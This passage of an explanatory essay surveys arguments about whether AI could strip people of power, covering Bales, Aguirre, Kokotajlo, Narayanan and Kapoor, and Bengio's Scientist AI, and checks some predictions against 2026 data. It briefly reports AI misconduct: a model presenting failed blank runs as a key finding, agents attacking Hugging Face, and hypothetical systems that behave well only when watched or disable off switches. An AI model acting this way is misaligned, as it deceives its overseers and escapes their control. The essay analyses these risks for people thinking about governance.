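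In the early stage of the invented economy, AI does more of the work and both workers and owners earn more, which fits his point. But AI agents could come to hold most of the world's power even while people were richer than ever in absolute terms.

Bales describes three ways humans could still lose out. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build a decent life for themselves, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is heading. One can happen without the others. For example, if AI systems used the rest of the galaxy but left most of the Earth's resources to humans, people could live well and govern themselves but have no say in almost everything else that happened.

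Each outcome depends on particular conditions. Domination is most likely in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI systems are strong enough to control people but still want human labour or fear human resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more likely if some systems have broad goals, such as making as much money as possible forever, than if they have narrow ones, such as advising on one share purchase within the next minute. Bales finds the existing arguments for extreme versions of these conditions speculative, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

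His argument concerns systems that actively seize power, and he sets gradual processes aside. He allows in his footnotes that many systems with narrow goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, as locusts can strip a field although each eats very little. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar. Their scenario leads most directly to disenfranchisement, and to incapacitation only if nothing replaces people's lost wages. Domination might come from an automated state that no longer had to listen to its citizens, whether or not an AI system ran it.

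### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Companies and governments that race to build the most capable AI expect to become more powerful if they win. Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that they would be disappointed. A tool adds to its owner's power, but a sufficiently capable agent would absorb it. Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He says that meaningful control requires five things:

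1. Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing.
2. Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
3. Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it will not cross.
4. Decision override: they can reverse its decisions.
5. Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

To show how these could fail, he imagines a human chief executive who runs a fast-growing company but experiences time at a fiftieth of its employees' speed. During one eight-hour day for the executive, each employee puts in 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. The executive can read only summaries, which the staff write. By the time an order to cancel a contract arrives, the company may have signed three others that depend on it. New goals and limits take effect long after the situation that prompted them. The executive can still close the company, but doing so would destroy everything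 the executive owns. Each day, the sensible choice is to delegate a little more.

Human rulers have lost power in a similar way. The Merovingian kings of the Franks let officials called mayors of the palace run their government and armies. By the early eighth century the kings had little left but the title, and in 751 the mayor Pepin became king himself.

Aguirre gives three reasons to expect the same from superintelligent AI. A system whose goals conflict with its owner's would be faster and better at strategy than its owner in any struggle over control. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and deeply for humans to have meaningful control over it. Commercial and military competition would also push people to delegate before they had reliable safeguards. He concludes that control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable on the current path, though he says formally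 verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually, might make it possible.

Today's systems are a long way from this scenario. OpenAI's September pause suggests that people can still shut down a model in an emergency, at least during training, though it is already doubtful whether they can understand these systems.

The executive in the analogy may also be able to keep control without following all of the staff's work. Most of an airline's shareholders can't fly its planes or read a maintenance log, so they rely on auditors, regulators and the right to dismiss the managers. The slow executive could likewise use other AI systems as fast auditors, although that protection would fail if the auditors sided with the staff.

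If the staff are devoted to the slow executive, the company will achieve far more of what the executive wants than it could at human speed, so in Bales's terms the executive has gained power-to. But the executive has lost any way to take the power back if the staff's aims change.

### If the AI obeys

Other people worry more about AI that stays under control. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. About ten minds would decide almost everything, according to whatever values somebody had managed to give them. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers, officials and engineers would not depend, as Ceaușescu did, on an army of people who might change their minds.

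The *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, which condenses an earlier essay by Aguirre, also warns that a few giant companies could absorb much of society's activity into their AI systems, then take over governments or come under government control. Aguirre proposes building powerful tools instead of autonomous agents.

The two outcomes might feel much the same to most people, but they differ in who holds the power. If Aguirre is right about control, AI agents will hold it. If the systems obey, a few humans will hold it and use the AI as their tool. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the first danger and could increase the second. Kokotajlo wants democratic processes to choose the values of such systems, so that neither the AI nor its owners choose them alone.

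One danger could also lead to the other. The owners might use obedient AI to push everyone else out of power, then find that they could no longer supervise the systems they relied on.

### Competing, voting and owning

Competition offers some protection against domination by a small group of owners. If several companies sell similar AI, they have to cut prices, and their customers get much of the benefit. Rival states can also stop one another from dominating the world. But competition also drives gradual disempowerment, because anyone who keeps people in a job that AI does better will tend to lose to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that give up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens' influence will become weaker than those that don't. Kokotajlo describes the same pressure between the United States and China, each worried that the other will automate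 first.

Competition punishes a loss of control that people notice quickly. A bank whose AI agent gave away deposits, as Claudius gave away tungsten cubes, would not last long. So companies have a reason to delegate to AI systems only what they can handle. This incentive does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a company's AI managers could serve its shareholders well in an economy with almost no jobs.

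Governments can limit competition by making everyone follow the same rules. Rich countries ban child labour and regulate working hours, although individual employers might gain by ignoring those laws. But workers won many of these protections partly by striking, and a strike has no effect on a factory that runs without workers. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI can own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around them as the forbidden activity becomes more valuable.

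Pensioners are the best evidence that votes can be enough to protect people who do little paid work, since few politicians dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work would lack, such as savings and children with jobs. Their votes also count only because officials and soldiers respect election results. An electorate therefore has most leverage while the state still needs people to staff its offices and army, as every state still does. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is currently possible to intervene.

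Ownership could outlast wages, but it isn't permanent either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose ordinary people own half of an economy's wealth, in assets that grow by 5% a year, while the other half is in AI businesses that grow by 20%. After ten years people own about 21% of the total, and after twenty about 6%, even though their wealth has more than doubled.

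A public fund with a stake in every AI business would avoid this if the businesses had shares to sell. Argentina's proposed companies without shareholders would have none. The fund would also have to use its votes. Most people who own shares through a pension have never voted at a company meeting, because a fund manager votes for them. If that manager starts asking an AI system how to vote, the savers will still own the companies and collect the profits, but they will have even less influence over what the companies decide.

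## The opposing case: AI as normal technology, and AI built as a tool

People could gradually lose power only if companies and governments let AI systems make most of their decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with people in charge throughout. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known statement of this view.

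"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that treating it as a separate species is neither accurate nor useful. A normal technology can still be important, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as examples. The paper offers this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. A reader could accept one of these and reject another.

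### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new technology passes through stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into products, such as an editor that writes code. Then people have to adopt the products and change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan points out that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

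"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the old layout and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and trained staff differently. The whole change took about forty years.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, but the public couldn't hail a driverless car until 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of cases. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed it, however, so the example is also evidence against slow adoption.

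*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a good point, because slow adoption affects when AI systems might gain power but not who has it in the end. The East India Company, for example, took more than a century to become a government.

### Capability without power

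Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should focus less on intelligence and more on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They attribute humans' rise to better tools rather than better brains, much as others attribute humans' dominance over apes to culture. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI system with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system is more intelligent than those people.

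They also expect many tasks to leave little room for superhuman skill. Forecasting shows why. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and that no available information could improve on that figure. A common way to mark a forecast f is by its squared error, which on average comes to

0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, where lower is better. A decent human forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22. The perfect forecaster's error comes from chance, and no amount of intelligence can remove it.

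They drew two testable predictions from this. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. The second was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Chess gives a reason to doubt the first part of this argument. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. For some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because few real tasks expose human limits so badly. But their comparison still assumes that the AI is helping. People whose AI advisers have other aims, as in Kokotajlo's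 imagined war, might be worse off than people with no advisers.

Even if AI can only ever be slightly better than people, that may also be enough for it to gain power. A casino keeps less than 3% of the money bet on European roulette, but it gets rich because people place so many bets.

### Why people might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make powerful AI systems safe with the many methods that fall between isolating them and giving them the right values, the two options that arguments about AI risk often present. Engineers already use most of these methods on other systems. A company can limit which files an agent may open, monitor what it does, require a person to approve certain actions, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, much as tending machines did after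 the industrial revolution, and they don't think this requires a technical breakthrough.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies also have commercial reasons to keep control of their AI systems. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept expanding.

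A simple calculation shows when a business would go on checking its AI system's work. Let q be the chance that a piece of work is right, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and r the cost of a check that catches every error. Checking is worthwhile as long as

(1 − q) × L > r

If a check takes two hours and an error takes 40 hours to fix, checking stops being worthwhile once the system is right more than 95% of the time. If an error takes 4,000 hours to fix, the threshold is 99.95%. So people should keep control longest where mistakes take the most work to fix, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But they would eventually give it up, one kind of task at a time, as systems became more reliable.

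The calculation also treats errors as accidents. A system that behaves well only while somebody is watching would have a misleadingly high q. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people can control advanced AI without making sure it has acceptable goals. Pachocki's account of how monitoring is getting harder supports this objection.

### The predictions in late 2026

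When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. According to Gallup, 4% of American employees used AI at work every day in mid-2024, 8% in mid-2025 and 16% in the third quarter of 2026. In Census Bureau figures from December, a quarter of American businesses use AI, but over 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Stewart also reports that near-daily AI use more than doubled.

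These figures fit the essay only partly. Most employees still don't use AI daily, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. But if growth continued at the same rate, about 64% would use it daily by the end of 2028, so adoption would take years rather than decades. However, growth usually slows when only reluctant people are left, and daily use might mean only asking a chatbot to tidy up an email. Workplaces have hardly begun the kind of reorganisation that made electricity productive.

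In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and only company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
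|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
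| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

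Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the last row of the table. Capabilities improved rapidly while the wider economy barely changed, which is hard to explain without bottlenecks of the kind they describe. Revenue fits their view less well, because it measures what customers pay for, but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP.

Tests on ordinary office work help to explain the gap. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks its own staff regularly do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low length limit that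 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing.

All six models also failed Hong's November round. The newer Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model closed almost half of the remaining gap in about three weeks. Improvement of this kind has little economic effect until a model can do a whole task, and then the effect is sudden. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate it.

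Recent results count against the prediction about forecasting. Dan Gardner recalls in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that at the end of 2024 no AI had finished in the top 100 of a major forecasting competition. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

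The prediction still holds if read literally, since matching a team of professionals isn't meaningfully outperforming it. The tie could even be a sign of the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor described. The AI systems and the professionals should stay close together if chance accounts for most of the remaining error. But if the AI systems pull well ahead over the next year or so, the ceiling was higher than the essay assumed.

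There is already evidence against their second prediction. In a 2025 experiment led by Philipp Schoenegger, participants earned money for correct quiz answers while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. The model was better than the human persuaders at talking participants into wrong answers, even though the humans were paid for success. Losing a small bonus is only mildly against a person's interests, however, and nobody has shown that AI could persuade people to give up something they care about more.

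### Their view in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers came to accept their thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations, because a single product is weak evidence of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, an impressive score on a mathematics test doesn't refute their thesis.

But their prediction has become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is right "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, since he thinks no laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes his view harder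 to refute, because many of his opponents expect rapid self-improvement.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can mark and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trial, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

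The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI has been slow to affect jobs, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. He still thinks AI is abnormally dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their most important concession is that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first.

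An AI agent that acts against its makers' wishes can also do harm without any firm adopting it first, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But to hold power for long, an agent would usually need people to trust it with money, computers or influence, and people could notice and refuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For years, programs that anyone can download have been better at finding software flaws than any unaided person. But these programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to give schools, hospitals and power grids similar help against AI-assisted attacks, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also work against a hostile AI agent, but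 they would do little about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't involve an attack.

### Can an agent's makers still be responsible?

In *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) disputes Harari's claim, made on American television, that the most important thing to understand about AI is that it is an agent and not a tool. She calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do this. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners of similar standing who can bear moral responsibility. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that people who speak of machines as rivals are really transferring agency to those who design and control them.

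Part of this disagreement is about words. Margaryan could accept that an AI agent makes plans and still deny that it has intentions. For a question about power, it is enough that the agent acts as if it had intentions, as corporations do. Margaryan also argues that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. Harari could agree and still doubt that it will.

Her worry about responsibility is more practical, because companies have tried to blame their software. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

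The airline would have lost even if its chatbot had been an agent in every sense. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, even though staff have intentions of their own. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, who is normally responsible for what the agent does. So calling an AI system an agent doesn't have to excuse the company behind it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system causes harm in a way that its makers couldn't have foreseen, because a court that looks for negligence may find none. Many legal systems apply strict liability to tigers and explosives, so the owner pays for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution, and legislators could treat AI agents in the same way. Victims would then have someone to sue, but strict liability wouldn't by itself give the company control of its agent, and no company could pay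 for a harm on the scale that Carlsmith has in mind.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the danger from AI agents is real and that companies should stop racing to build them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without having goals of its own.

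The system would have two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. It gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well, and its answer is an average over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a separate AI agent proposes deleting a hospital's patient records that look like duplicates. The Scientist AI gives 90% weight to the theory that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them does no harm. It gives 10% to the theory that some belong to different patients with the same name, in which case deleting them has a 50% chance of hurting someone. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If the hospital allows at most 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have approved it.

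Bengio and colleagues also want the system to learn from text differently. An ordinary language model first learns to imitate what people write, including what they write about wanting to survive. A Scientist AI would instead treat each sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, then try to explain why they did. The writer might be right, mistaken or lying.

The system would keep no memory from one question to the next and would output only the probabilities that its theories imply. Its training must not reward it for what happens after people read an answer. If it were rewarded whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to predict bank failures, because a believable prediction can start a run that makes the bank fail.

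There are technical doubts about this approach. No computer can weigh every possible theory, so a neural network would have to learn to find the good ones. Training would shape that network more than design would, and it might contain errors or unwanted tendencies that nobody noticed. But an unwanted goal would have fewer ways to take effect in a system that can't send messages or run programs.

### How to turn a tool into an agent

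The easiest way to defeat the plan would be to write a short program that lists possible actions, queries the Scientist AI for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carries out the most promising one, and repeats. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would meet Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner, although neither does alone.

The program's final goal would at least be visible, because a person has to write it in. But the program might still choose dangerous instrumental goals, such as disabling its off switch. The Scientist AI could also estimate the harm of each action, as in the hospital example, but only if the program's owner asked it to. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on laws and safeguards as well as design.

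A second problem is market competition. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would lose to agents because a tool has to wait for someone to read its answer and act on it. If an AI tool finds the faults in 200 shops' sales reports, 200 managers still have to fix them. An agent could also learn faster by choosing its own experiments. Companies already sell coding agents, so this pressure is real.

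Anthony Aguirre tries to change those incentives in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He separates three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy but can only drive. AlphaFold is very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but that task is narrow and it takes no actions. A chatbot that waits for questions can be general and intelligent without being very autonomous. Aguirre would allow systems with high levels of one or two of these properties, but not all three. Today's agents already combine the three to some degree, so his rule would have to limit products that companies already sell.

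Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems near the combination of all three and lighter rules for those that clearly lack one. This could make tools more profitable than agents. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool but has a 1% annual chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. A company worth only $2 billion would choose the agent, because it would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion, which limits its expected loss to $20 million a year. Aguirre wants liability to extend to other firms involved and in some cases to executives personally, which would partly solve this problem.

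People have given up profitable technologies before. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. AI tools could similarly substitute for AI agents, since a cure for a disease is worth just as much if a person has to run the trials. But tools are a poorer substitute where speed matters, such as in defending a computer network or trading shares, and rivals would be most tempted to cheat in those areas.

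Aguirre would back up liability with caps on computing power, including a limit of 10^27 operations for training a model, roughly fifty times what GPT-4 probably needed. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and open models are only months behind the best. They may underrate how much hardware limits AI development, since training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips that few factories can make. But as methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed cap would become less effective every year. Aguirre could answer that governments should keep lowering the cap, but that would require lasting government control over AI research, which Kapoor and Narayanan are trying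 to avoid.
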